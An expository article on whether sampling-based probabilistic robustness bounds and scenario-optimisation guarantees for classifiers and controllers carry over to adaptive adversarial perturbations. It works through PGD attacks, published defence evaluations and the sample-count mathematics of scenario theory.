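# Whether sampling-based probabilistic guarantees transfer to adaptive adversarial perturbations

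## What does a sampling-based guarantee promise, and what does an attacker look for?

A sampling-based probabilistic guarantee is a bound on how often a system fails, calculated from tests under randomly drawn conditions. Engineers use such bounds for controllers, neural networks and other systems that have too many possible operating conditions to check one by one. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the system's output wrong. Random testing is mostly a topic in reliability engineering and adversarial perturbations in computer security, but both matter when someone deploys a system with a low measured failure rate where other people want it to fail.

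### One image and 688 random perturbations

An image classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose one correctly labels a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as n = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A tester wants to know whether slight noise would make it mislabel the photograph. She lets each number change by at most r = 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The permitted changes form the *perturbation set*, and r is its radius. She draws 688 perturbations uniformly and independently from this set, runs the classifier on each altered image and finds no errors.

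Let V be the *violation probability*, here the chance that one more perturbation from the same distribution causes an error. If V were above 1%, each draw would pass with probability below 0.99, and all 688 would pass with probability below 0.99 to the power 688, which is just under 0.001. So either V is at most 1%, or the tester saw a result that had less than a 0.1% chance of occurring. She reports with 99.9% confidence that V is at most ε = 1%. The remaining 0.1% is β, the *confidence failure*, which is the probability that misleading draws lead her to state a false bound.

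If a run has no errors, N draws suffice when N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). With β still at 0.001, a bound of 0.1% takes 6,905 draws and a bound of one in a million takes about 6.9 million. No finite number of draws brings ε to zero. Much of the method's appeal is that the formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates n, so the 688 draws needed for a 1% bound would also suffice for a photograph of three million numbers. The rule assumes that the tester fixed the classifier before drawing the samples. Scenario optimisation, the subject of the next section, covers the harder case in which the samples also help to choose the design.

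Both probabilities are needed. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists the condition "V is at most ε" alone as unverifiable from samples, because a finite sample supports only a statement about the probability that the condition holds. Researchers do not always distinguish the two probabilities in published figures, so a "99.99% guarantee" may refer to 1 − ε, 1 − β or some mixture.

A *certificate* is a statement, issued for a model or for an input, that failures are absent or rare within a stated perturbation set. The tester's certificate says "rare". To see what it leaves open, it helps to write failure in terms of the *margin* m, the amount by which the score of the correct label exceeds the best competing score. The classifier is right when m is positive and wrong when m is zero or less (counting ties as errors). For an image x and a perturbation δ:

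- the tester has bounded the probability that m(x + δ) ≤ 0 when δ is random;
- an attacker wants to know whether the minimum of m(x + δ), over every δ in the set, is zero or less.

The tester and the attacker examine the same function on the same perturbation set. If half a percent of that set consists of failures, the tester's certificate is true, but the attacker can still find a failing perturbation, and finding one does not refute the certificate.

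### How an attacker searches

Attackers differ in what they know. Sensor noise is the limiting case, with no knowledge and no aim. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box attacker also knows the network's architecture and its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also give the white-box attacker full access to the defence. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers it will use at run time, but not their values. All of these attackers control the perturbation, within the permitted set, but cannot alter the weights, the true label or r. It also matters whether an attacker can choose which image to perturb, as some can.

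An *adaptive attacker* uses knowledge of the deployed system and its defence to choose inputs, and in the strongest case also knows the tester's 688 samples. An attacker who has the model's weights but runs a standard attack unchanged is not adaptive.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set it out as follows. The attacker picks a loss function L, a number that should be large when the classifier is wrong, and starts from a random point in the perturbation set. He computes the gradient of L with respect to the input, that is, how L would respond to a tiny change in each of the 3,072 numbers. He then moves every number by a small step α in whichever direction raises L, clips the result so that it stays within the set, and repeats:

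x_(i+1) = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i)) )

Here Proj is the clipping operation, and the sign rule applies when r limits each coordinate separately. The word "descent" fits if it refers to the margin, which the attacker is trying to reduce. A typical setting is ten steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255, which is enough to cross the set from one side to the other. The attacker uses each gradient to choose how to change all 3,072 coordinates at once in the next step, whereas the tester learns only pass or fail from each random draw.

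When PGD finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the search may have failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which left the model's failures in place but corrupted the gradient that PGD follows. Some of these defences contained an operation with no useful derivative. Others were randomised, or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Fairly simple changes to the attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One change was to run the operation without a derivative as it stands and substitute a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Another was to average the gradient over many draws of a randomised defence.

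Random sampling has a minor role in that paper, as a check on the attack. If 100,000 or more random points in the perturbation set include a failure where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is faulty.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an evaluation described as adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using well-known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change of input changes which values survive, so the gradient carries no useful information. Standard PGD therefore fails against such a network, which makes the network appear robust. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they conclude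 that an attack always needs tuning to the specific defence.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it was well adapted to the defence. Even then it is not proof, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a later attack may lower that limit.

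### The same networks under noise and under attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, ran both kinds of test on 229 trained networks. One was a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs in ten classes, each photograph exactly the size used above. Under uniform noise of radius 8/255, images the network had classified correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time on average. For 89.82% of those images, the estimated failure probability was at most 1%. Under PGD with 20 steps, accuracy over the whole test set was 0.0%.

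The 89.82% is an estimate, not a certificate, because the benchmark drew only 100 perturbations per image. With 100 draws and no errors, the upper bound on V at 99.9% confidence is about 6.7%, well above 1%. More draws would make the noise figures more precise but would not change the figure under attack.

Training the same architecture on images with added uniform noise raised average accuracy under noise to 99.12% but left accuracy under PGD at 0.05%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbations found by PGD, gave 99.63% under noise and 49.46% under PGD. The two networks therefore differ by about half a percentage point under noise and about 49 points under PGD. Across the benchmark, adversarial training generally improved both scores, while training on random noise mostly brought little or no improvement against strong attacks.

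The two scores can even move in opposite directions. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) modified adversarial training to give less weight to the most extreme perturbations. Compared with PGD training, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their largest random noise from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 45.80% to 32.53%. They consider this trade consistent with their aim of lowering the overall probability of failure. It may well be a good trade for a camera in fog, but it is plainly a bad one for a model facing an attacker.

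### Three promises

"Robust to perturbations of size r" can mean at least three things, depending on who or what picks the input and the perturbation.

| Promise | Input | Perturbation | What has to hold | Methods that can support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | random | random | a random perturbation of a random input causes a failure with probability at most ε | random testing; scenario optimisation; analytical bounds for a stated noise distribution |
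| Worst-case robustness at random inputs | random | worst in the set | for all but a small share of inputs, no perturbation in the set causes a failure | formal verification of each sampled input; randomised smoothing |
| Worst-case robustness everywhere | every | every | no perturbation of any input causes a failure | proofs that cover the whole input space |

The tester's certificate is a version of probabilistic robustness for one fixed image. Averaging over images gives the version in the table. Attacks such as PGD cannot establish any of these guarantees, but they can refute worst-case robustness at a given input.

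Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed probabilistic robustness for "non-adversarial settings", arguing that a failure at a very unlikely input may be acceptable when nobody is looking for it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise assigns worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to reliability, where the aim is to keep risk below a tolerable level. Even without an attacker, the tester has to supply a distribution, and the distribution of real noise is seldom known. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this case.

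How much depends on that assumption is clearest where one method yields both kinds of certificate. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below the network's margin throughout the perturbation set. If its minimum over the set is positive, no perturbation can cause a failure, which is a worst-case certificate. If instead one assumes that the noise follows a known distribution, the same linear function gives a lower bound on the probability that the margin stays positive. Asking for a probability of 99.99% in place of certainty let them certify radii up to 78.9% larger for small networks and up to 32.8% larger for large ones. The extra radius comes entirely from the noise assumption, and an attacker is under no obligation to respect it. (Their "confidence level" of 99.99% is 1 − ε in the terms used above. The calculation uses no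 samples, so there is no β.)

A method's use of randomness does not determine which guarantee it gives. Randomised smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, but Zhao points out that it certifies a safe radius. The 688-draw calculation can also support a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the tester draws 688 random *images* and a verifier proves, for each one, that no perturbation in the set causes an error. Then, with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of images from that distribution are open to attack. This is worst-case robustness at random inputs, and it holds because the attacker chooses the perturbation but not the image. An attacker who can also choose the image will look for any vulnerable images that remain.

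Worst-case robustness at every input would stop the attacker, but the literal condition is too strong. Mangal and colleagues write it as f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs within a radius r of each other, and expect most real networks to violate it. In fact, every useful classifier must violate it, because a chain of steps smaller than r connects any two images, and if the label can't change at any step, all images have the same label. A workable version has to restrict the condition to a specified class of inputs, or limit how fast the scores may change while allowing the labels to differ.

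A tester with a sampled bound knows that failures are improbable under the distribution she chose over the perturbation set. She knows nothing directly about the points she did not draw. What else must be true of the network, the distribution or the way the system classifies before she can conclude that the minimum margin is positive for a typical input, or for every input in a stated class?

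## How does scenario optimisation turn samples into a bound on failures?

If the tester had tuned her classifier on the same 688 perturbations, the 688 passes would have been much weaker evidence, because she would have picked the classifier for passing them. Engineers have the same problem whenever they use sampled conditions to choose a design. Scenario optimisation gives them a bound on failures that accounts for using the samples to make that choice.

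### Three programs

Suppose an engineer wants to predict a quantity y from a measurement u. She draws a straight band across a plot of past points (u, y) and wants it to be as narrow as possible while still containing future points. She chooses three numbers, the band's slope, height and half-width, so the decision dimension is d = 3. Let θ be these numbers, δ an uncertain condition (here one point) and Δ the set of all possible conditions. The design θ works for δ when f(θ, δ) ≤ 0. For the band, f is the point's vertical distance from the middle line minus the half-width. She minimises the objective c·θ, a weighted sum of the design's numbers, which here is just the half-width.

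Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, set three versions of such a problem side by side:

- The *robust program* minimises c·θ subject to f(θ, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ in Δ.
- The *chance-constrained program* minimises c·θ subject to V(θ) ≤ ε, where V(θ) is the probability, under a distribution P, that f(θ, δ) > 0.
- The *scenario program* minimises c·θ subject to f(θ, δ_i) ≤ 0 for N conditions δ_1, …, δ_N drawn independently from P.

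The robust program usually has infinitely many constraints, and efficient methods exist only when f depends on δ in some simple way. The chance-constrained program, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, is also very hard to solve exactly. The scenario program is much easier when each constraint is convex, meaning that if two designs satisfy the constraint, so does every design on the straight line between them. Standard software can then solve it as an ordinary convex program with N constraints.

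The scenario program drops most of the constraints, so its optimal objective value is no higher than the robust program's, but its solution may fail under conditions that were not sampled. Calafiore and Campi solved a two-variable example both ways. The robust solution was (0.7795, 0.7795), with an objective value of −1.5590. With 19,999 samples, the scenario solution was (0.7798, 0.7795), with an objective value of −1.5594. The two solutions are almost identical, but the scenario solution exceeds a limit of 1 in one of the constraints by about 0.0003 in the worst case.

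### From support constraints to a bound

A scenario solution's failure rate on new conditions depends on how many of the samples determine it. A *support constraint* is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. If the engineer fits her band to 1,650 points, three of them determine it, and she could delete the other 1,647 without changing it.

Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints. The case d = 2 illustrates the proof. If there were three support constraints, numbered 1, 2 and 3, removing any one of them would let the solver reach a design with a lower objective value. This gives three designs, A1, A2 and A3, each satisfying every constraint except the one with its number. We can move each design in a straight line towards the original optimum until all three have the same objective value, slightly below the optimum's.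 The optimum satisfies every constraint, so by convexity each design still satisfies the constraints it satisfied before. The three designs now lie on a line of equal objective value, with one of them, say A2, between the other two. A1 and A3 both satisfy constraint 2, so by convexity A2 does too. A2 therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than the optimum, which is impossible. For larger d, the proof repeats this step, reducing the dimension by one each time.

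A leave-one-out argument bounds the expected value of V. Given N + 1 samples, we can leave out each one in turn, solve with the other N, and check whether the solution violates the omitted sample. It can do so only if that sample was a support constraint of the full set, so at most d of the N + 1 checks fail. Because all the samples are independent draws from P, the omitted one is equivalent to a fresh test case, and the expected value of V is at most d/(N + 1). Markov's inequality turns this into a statement with a confidence level: the probability that V exceeds ε is at most d/(ε(N + 1)).

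That last step is wasteful. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced it with the exact distribution of V for problems that have exactly d support constraints with probability one. They call these problems fully supported, and the band is one of them. Pick any d of the N samples, solve with those alone, and let v be the violation probability of the resulting design. The d samples are the support constraints of the whole program exactly when this design also passes the other N − d samples, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick d samples from N, and exactly one of them is right, so the probabilities add up to one:

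C(N, d) · E[(1 − v)^(N−d)] = 1, for every N ≥ d.

Only one distribution of v satisfies this for every N, namely the one in which v is at most a with probability a^d. To get the probability that V exceeds ε, they take the same average over values of v above ε only, and integrate by parts:

P{V > ε} = Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The sum is the probability of fewer than d hits in N tries when each try hits with probability ε. For convex problems that sometimes have fewer than d support constraints, the same sum is an upper bound. The proof for these problems enlarges the solution into a ball that touches d constraints, shifts the constraints slightly at random to remove coincidences, and lets the shifts shrink to zero. So for any convex problem, the engineer can choose ε and β and take the smallest N for which the sum is at most β.

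For the band with 1,650 points and ε = 1%, the sum is about 0.00001. For the same band, an intermediate bound in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) gives 48.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

### How many samples

The sum has to be solved for N numerically, so practitioners often use a simpler sufficient condition, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). The tutorial *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) presents this condition and credits the rearrangement to Calafiore. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 4, it gives 200 × (6.908 + 4) = 2,181.6, which rounds up to 2,182 samples. The table compares the successive conditions for these values.

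| Condition on N | Source | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 | Calafiore and Campi, 2005 | 399,999 |
| C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d) ≤ β | Calafiore and Campi, 2006 | 3,639 |
| Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β | Campi and Garatti, 2008 | 1,302 |
| N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | Campi and colleagues, 2009 | 2,182 |

In the simple condition, N grows in proportion to 1/ε, linearly with d and only logarithmically with 1/β. As before, it does not depend on the input dimension n. The number of points needed to check conditions on a regular grid grows exponentially with n, and Calafiore and Campi list avoiding this growth as one of the main advantages of random sampling.

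With d = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, and the condition becomes the 688-draw rule. The tester can therefore use the same 688 samples to bound the margin. She chooses the largest number t that satisfies t ≤ m(x + δ_i) for every sampled perturbation δ_i, which is the lowest margin she saw. With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of perturbations produce a lower margin. The theorem applies even though a neural network's margin is not a convex function of the perturbation, because the constraints need to be convex only in the number being chosen, t, and they are.

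Tuning the network itself on the samples would take far more of them. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so even if training were a convex problem, the simple condition would require more than two billion samples at ε = 1%.

### Refinements and what they cost

The basic program has to satisfy every sample, so one unusual sample can worsen the design. *Variable Robustness Control* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) argues that many applications don't need a 100% guarantee and that accepting 99%, for example, may improve performance considerably. One way to do this is to discard some of the sampled constraints. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) applies this method to control policies, such as one for a drone that has to reach a target in unknown wind. The paper evaluates a policy in sampled environments, and a user who excludes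 the k worst environments gets a higher guaranteed level of performance but also a higher bound on the risk of falling below it.

If the tester ignores the three lowest margins and reports the fourth lowest, she needs 1,302 draws instead of 688 to keep the same ε and β. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) note in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* that in larger problems, finding the best samples to discard is in general computationally intractable. Discarding has another drawback if there is an attacker, because every discarded sample that the final design violates is a known failure that anyone who obtains the samples can reuse.

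A second refinement uses the fact that many problems turn out to have far fewer than d support constraints. In the "wait-and-judge" approach, the engineer solves the program, counts the support constraints, and calculates the bound from that count. For convex programs, this requires the extra assumption that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution with probability one, which Shang and You (2019) consider mild in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*.

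Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, extended the idea to programs that may violate some samples at a penalty. They define the complexity s of a solution as the number of samples it violates plus the smallest number of further samples needed to reproduce it. The bound on V is then the number v between 0 and 1 that solves

C(N, s)(1 − v)^(N−s) = (β/N) Σ (m = s to N − 1) C(m, s)(1 − v)^(m−s).

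For N = 1,302 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.91% when s = 1, 1.39% when s = 4 and 6.4% when s = 50. The 2008 theorem guarantees 1% in advance for a convex problem with d = 4 and the same number of samples. Judging afterwards therefore gives a tighter bound if the complexity turns out to be low, but the engineer has to draw the samples before she knows the bound. Finding s exactly can require solving the program again for a huge number of subsets of the samples. A faster procedure removes satisfied samples one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the design unchanged. It may overestimate s, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid. If the engineer compares M designs and picks one, her confidence falls from 1 − β to 1 − Mβ.

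Garatti and Campi's result doesn't require convexity, but the 2008 theorem fails without it. Suppose each sample rules out an interval of values, and the program looks for the smallest θ ≥ 0 outside all of them. If the intervals lie end to end starting from zero, removing any one opens a gap and changes the solution. All N samples are then support constraints, although d = 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues treat a class of non-convex programs that includes those with yes-or-no decisions. The number of samples their bound requires grows linearly with the number of integer variables, whereas the number required by an earlier bound grew exponentially.

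Garatti and Campi replace convexity with conditions on how the solution responds to data. The solution must not depend on the order of the samples. Adding samples that the design already satisfies must leave the solution unchanged, and adding a sample that the design violates must change it (in their setting, by changing either the design or the count of violated samples). Their optimisation program meets these conditions if it finds the true minimum and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Ordinary neural-network training doesn't meet them, because an extra example that the network already classifies correctly still shifts the weights a little.

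For a trained network, the simplest substitute is the tester's method of fixing the design and then testing it on fresh samples. This works for any design, convex or not, even one that fails on some of the samples. In an example from Shang and You, a design fails on 10 of 100 fresh samples. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard limit for an unknown proportion, then puts V at no more than 30.45%, allowing a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong. However, the engineer can't also use those samples to improve the design.

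### The conditions

None of these bounds requires any knowledge of P, so engineers call them distribution-free. Garatti and Campi explain that for any particular set of samples, there may be a distribution that could have produced them and under which the design fails more often than the bound allows, but such a distribution would produce samples this misleading with probability at most β. The bound therefore holds even if an opponent chooses P, provided that he chooses it before the engineer draws her samples and doesn't change it afterwards.

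It is much less forgiving about the following points.

- The samples must be independent. The factor (1 − v)^(N−d) in the derivation counts N − d separate chances to expose a failure. A thousand consecutive frames of one video offer far fewer chances than that, so V can be well above ε while every frame passes.
- The test case must come from the distribution that produced the samples. Calafiore and Campi point out that P has a double role, since the engineer samples from it and also measures failures by it. If the distribution changes after sampling to one that favours the failures, the true failure rate can be anything up to 100% (a later section deals with limited changes).
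- The engineer must fix the design before anyone draws the test case. V(θ) is a probability over δ for a given θ, and it doesn't describe a δ that somebody picked after studying θ. For a similar reason she can't estimate V by counting failures among the samples she used for the design. Garatti and Campi warn that this count can be severely misleading, because optimisation favours designs that do well on those particular samples.
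- The problem must be convex in the design variables, or the engineer must use one of the substitutes above. Otherwise d no longer limits the number of support constraints, and the stated N may be far too small.

The condition about the distribution is easy to overlook when the data come from the system itself. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) describes a controller that stores its prediction errors and draws its scenarios from them at random. These draws are independent and need no model of the noise, but the theorem covers only a fresh draw from the stored errors. It covers the next real error only to the extent that the stored errors still represent it, so one version of the controller keeps collecting new errors during operation.

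An adaptive attacker violates the second and third conditions, because he waits until the design is final and then picks a test case on which it fails.

### Why a tiny β does not make up for ε

The required number of samples depends on β only through a logarithm, so reducing β takes relatively few extra samples. In one example, Campi and colleagues set β at one in ten billion and design a compensator, a device that cancels noise, for a system with uncertain parameters. With d = 3 and ε = 1%, they need 5,206 samples, and their design keeps the variance of the output at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. They describe a β this small as zero in practice, which is fair. But a smaller β only makes the engineer surer that V is at most 1%. Up to 1% of the systems may still exceed the limit, and the theorem doesn't restrict how far they exceed it.

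Calafiore and Campi give an extreme case. Let δ be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the program minimises θ, which must be at least zero for every δ and at least a million whenever δ ≤ 0.000001. The robust solution is a million. The chance-constrained solution is zero for any ε above one in a million, because the constraint is then allowed to fail on that interval.

A scenario program with 688 samples misses the interval with probability 99.93%, and then it also returns zero. Its certificate says that V is at most 1%, and V is in fact far below that. Lowering β from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises the number of samples to 2,292, which still miss the interval 99.77% of the time. Anyone who can choose δ can set it to zero, and the design then falls short by a million. Lowering ε would help, but the number of samples grows as 1/ε, and the engineer would first have to know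 how small the interval is. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues knew of no clear connection between a scenario solution and feasibility in the robust program. They did link the optimal costs of the two programs, but only under further assumptions, including a limit on how fast f can change from one condition to the next.

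## When does a small violation probability rule out a worst-case failure?

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give a one-variable example of a scenario solution that is certain to fail somewhere. An engineer wants the largest number θ between −1 and 1 that satisfies θ ≤ δ for every δ between 0 and 1. The answer is θ = 0, because δ can be 0. If she has only N random values of δ, the scenario program returns the smallest of them. If no single value of δ has positive probability, the smallest sample is above zero with probability one, and the solution violates the constraint for every δ below it. This is true for every N, so drawing more samples doesn't prevent the failure.

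More samples make the failure rarer and smaller. Suppose δ is uniform on [0, 1] and the smallest sample is 0.004. A fresh δ then violates the constraint with probability 0.004, and the worst violation, at δ = 0, is also 0.004. The smallest of N uniform draws is 1/(N + 1) on average. For 688 draws, that average is about 0.0015, and the smallest draw is at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. The engineer can be nearly sure that the violation probability and the worst violation are both small, but neither is zero.

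In general, when the worst conditions together have probability zero, random draws almost surely miss them, and a design that those conditions should limit slightly exceeds the limit they set. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that this happens, for example, when f is convex in δ and the boundary of the set has zero probability.

In this example, the engineer can subtract 0.01 from the scenario solution to get a result that satisfies every constraint with 99.9% confidence, and she gives up very little. This works because the violation changes no faster than δ does and because the samples reach every part of the range. A small violation probability can also rule out worst-case failures in other problems with these two properties.

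### From rare violations to small ones

For a design θ, let w be the largest value of f(θ, δ) over all conditions δ, so that w is the worst violation if it is positive. A random condition comes within a slack t of this worst case when f(θ, δ) > w − t. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call h(ε) a *uniform level-set bound* if, for every design, the probability of coming within t exceeds ε whenever t > h(ε), which means near-worst conditions can't be too rare.

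The lemma is that if V(θ) ≤ ε, then f(θ, δ) ≤ h(ε) for every δ. If w is zero or less, there is nothing to prove. If w is positive, we can set t = w. The conditions under which f exceeds w − t = 0 are then exactly the violating ones, and their probability is V(θ), which is at most ε. So w cannot exceed h(ε).

To calculate h they need two assumptions. One is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f changes with the condition: moving δ by a distance s changes f by at most L·s, whatever the design. (This L has nothing to do with the loss function in PGD.) The other is that the sampling distribution covers the whole set, in the sense that every ball of radius s, centred on any condition, has probability at least g(s), where g is strictly increasing. A condition within t/L of the worst one then has a value of f within t of w. Such conditions fill a ball of radius t/L, which has probability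 at least g(t/L). This exceeds ε once t exceeds L·g⁻¹(ε), so

h(ε) = L·g⁻¹(ε).

In the one-variable example, L = 1 and the points within distance s of 0 have total probability s, so h(ε) = ε, which matches the direct calculation.

Campi and Garatti's scenario theorem guarantees the lemma's premise, V(θ) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − β, and the lemma adds no further chance of error. An engineer who wants no violations can solve the scenario program with the stricter constraint f ≤ −γ and choose ε so that h(ε) ≤ γ. The worst-case value of f then exceeds −γ by at most h(ε), so f is at most zero everywhere.

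Kanamori and Takeda made an earlier form of this argument in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, a 2010 preprint that became a journal article in 2012. They worked out the bound for spheres and some other shapes, and in their figures it weakens as the number of uncertain parameters grows. In one example the conditions fill a sphere of radius 1, L is at most 1, the design has ten variables and β is 0.01. With 18,779 samples, V is at most 0.001 for any number of parameters, but the worst violation is at most 0.135 for three uncertain parameters, 0.584 for ten and 0.833 for twenty. With 2,083 samples, the bounds for three and twenty parameters are 0.283 and 0.963. Using nine times as many samples therefore more than halves the bound for three parameters but lowers it by less than 14% for twenty.

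Kanamori and Takeda also consider unbounded noise, such as a normal distribution, under which the worst violation may be infinite. For this case, they bound the violation only over a sphere that contains, say, 99% of the noise. That is reasonable for random noise, but the bound does not cover an attacker who can choose perturbations outside the sphere.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also use h to bound the difference between the optimal values of the robust and scenario programs. If some design satisfies every constraint with a positive margin, this difference is at most h(ε) times a constant, again with confidence 1 − β. One of their test problems, which has a known solution, is to maximise x₁ + x₂, with each between 0 and 1, subject to x₁ cos δ + x₂ sin δ ≤ 1 for every angle δ. At ε = 1%, the bound on the difference is 0.089, but the best possible design with V ≤ 1% improves on the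 robust optimum by only 0.0007. The bound is so loose because it assumes that f falls away from its peak at the full rate L, whereas here the peak is smooth and nearly flat.

Wang and Jungers, in *On objective function value performance of the scenario approach under regularity conditions*, tighten the bound on the objective value without using the violation probability. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d conditions determine the robust optimum, so a sample near each of them is enough. If the ball around each condition has probability ε, the chance that N samples miss at least one ball is at most d(1 − ε)^N. With d = 4 and ε = 0.01, keeping that chance below β = 0.001 takes 826 samples instead of 1,302. Their proof requires the sampling distribution to cover only the neighbourhoods of those conditions, although the engineer seldom knows in advance where they are. The radius of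 each ball still depends on the number of uncertain parameters.

The method can be practical when there is a single uncertain parameter. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues design a filter with 55 coefficients to detect an intruder who tampers with the control signals of a small power network. Ordinary changes in electrical load also disturb the filter, so the alarm threshold must be high enough that no such change sets off the alarm. They model the load as a sum of 31 terms whose sizes all depend on one number between 0 and 1, which gives h(ε) = 0.14ε. With 22,618 samples and β = 0.01, the threshold has to be only 0.0005 above the sampled worst case. Although the load signal is a curve, g depends on the number of independent ways the signal can vary.

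### The same argument for a fixed classifier

The tester in the first section has no design to choose. Her classifier is fixed, and she wants to know whether any permitted perturbation makes its margin m zero or less. Let L now limit how fast the margin changes with the perturbation, and let γ be a positive number. The argument becomes:

*If the margin exceeds γ except on perturbations of total probability at most ε, and ε is below g(γ/L), then no permitted perturbation causes a failure.*

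Suppose, for contradiction, that some permitted δ* causes a failure, so that m(x + δ*) ≤ 0. Every perturbation within γ/L of δ* has a margin at most L·(γ/L) = γ higher, so its margin is at most γ. These perturbations have probability at least g(γ/L), which is more than ε. This contradicts the bound of ε on the total probability of perturbations with a margin of γ or less.

To use this result, the tester has to record each draw's margin, not just whether it passed, and count a draw as clean only if its margin is above γ. The formula from the first section then gives the number of clean draws she needs for a given ε and β. Unless her draws were misleading, which had probability at most β, the minimum margin over the whole set is positive. An adaptive attacker confined to that set then cannot find a failure, even if he has the weights, the defence and a list of her samples.

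The samples don't need to come close to every perturbation in the set, because the classifier is fixed before the draws. Any failing perturbation is therefore fixed too, and one draw in the ball around it is enough to reveal a margin of γ or less. The tester doesn't know where that ball is, so she has to assume it lies where her distribution puts the least probability.

### Three parameters and 784 pixels

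The number of samples needed depends on g. Suppose that each of n numbers can vary independently from −r to r, and that the tester samples uniformly from this box and measures distance by the largest change in any one number. A ball of radius s is then a cube with sides of 2s. If its centre is a corner of the box, only a cube with sides of s lies inside the box, so g(s) = (s/2r)^n. If γ/L is one tenth of r, the margin can't fall from γ to zero over a shorter distance than that, and ε must be below (1/20)^n.

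Three parameters might describe an image's rotation and its shifts in two directions, each rescaled to run from −r to r. In that case ε must be below 1/8,000, and the tester needs 55,259 clean samples at β = 0.001, which a computer can classify quickly. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and ε must be below about 10^−1020.

| Parameters n | ε must be below | Random samples, β = 0.001 | Points on a regular grid | Random samples if L is ten times larger |
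|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 135 | 10 | 1,379 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 55,259 | 1,000 | 55 million |
| 10 | 10^−13 | 7 × 10^13 | 10^10 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 784 | 10^−1020 | 7 × 10^1020 | 10^784 | 7 × 10^1804 |

The grid column applies if the tester can choose the perturbations herself. With ten evenly spaced values per parameter, every point of the box is within r/10 of a grid point. If the margin exceeds γ at all 1,000 grid points, the same Lipschitz argument shows with certainty that there are no failures, so no β is needed. Random sampling therefore loses its usual advantage over grids when the tester wants a worst-case guarantee from L alone, and in this example the grid needs fewer tests at every n. Random samples are still useful when she can't set the conditions herself, or when she wants a bound on V that doesn't depend on L.

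A different sampling distribution wouldn't help in the 784-pixel case. Eleven evenly spaced values per pixel, from −r to r, define 11^784 perturbations, which is more than 10^816, and the cubes of radius r/10 around them don't overlap. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so under any distribution at least one cube has probability below 10^−816. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that, in general, the number of non-overlapping balls of radius s grows as s^−n as s shrinks, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with n. They consider this inherent in bounding a robust optimum by sampling. Kanamori and Takeda found the same growth at much smaller n, in a portfolio problem where they fixed the design first and then used fresh samples to bound its worst case. For a slack of about 0.2 at β = 0.01, they needed 1,243 samples with 3 assets, about 114 million with 10, and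 1.3 × 10^15 with 20.

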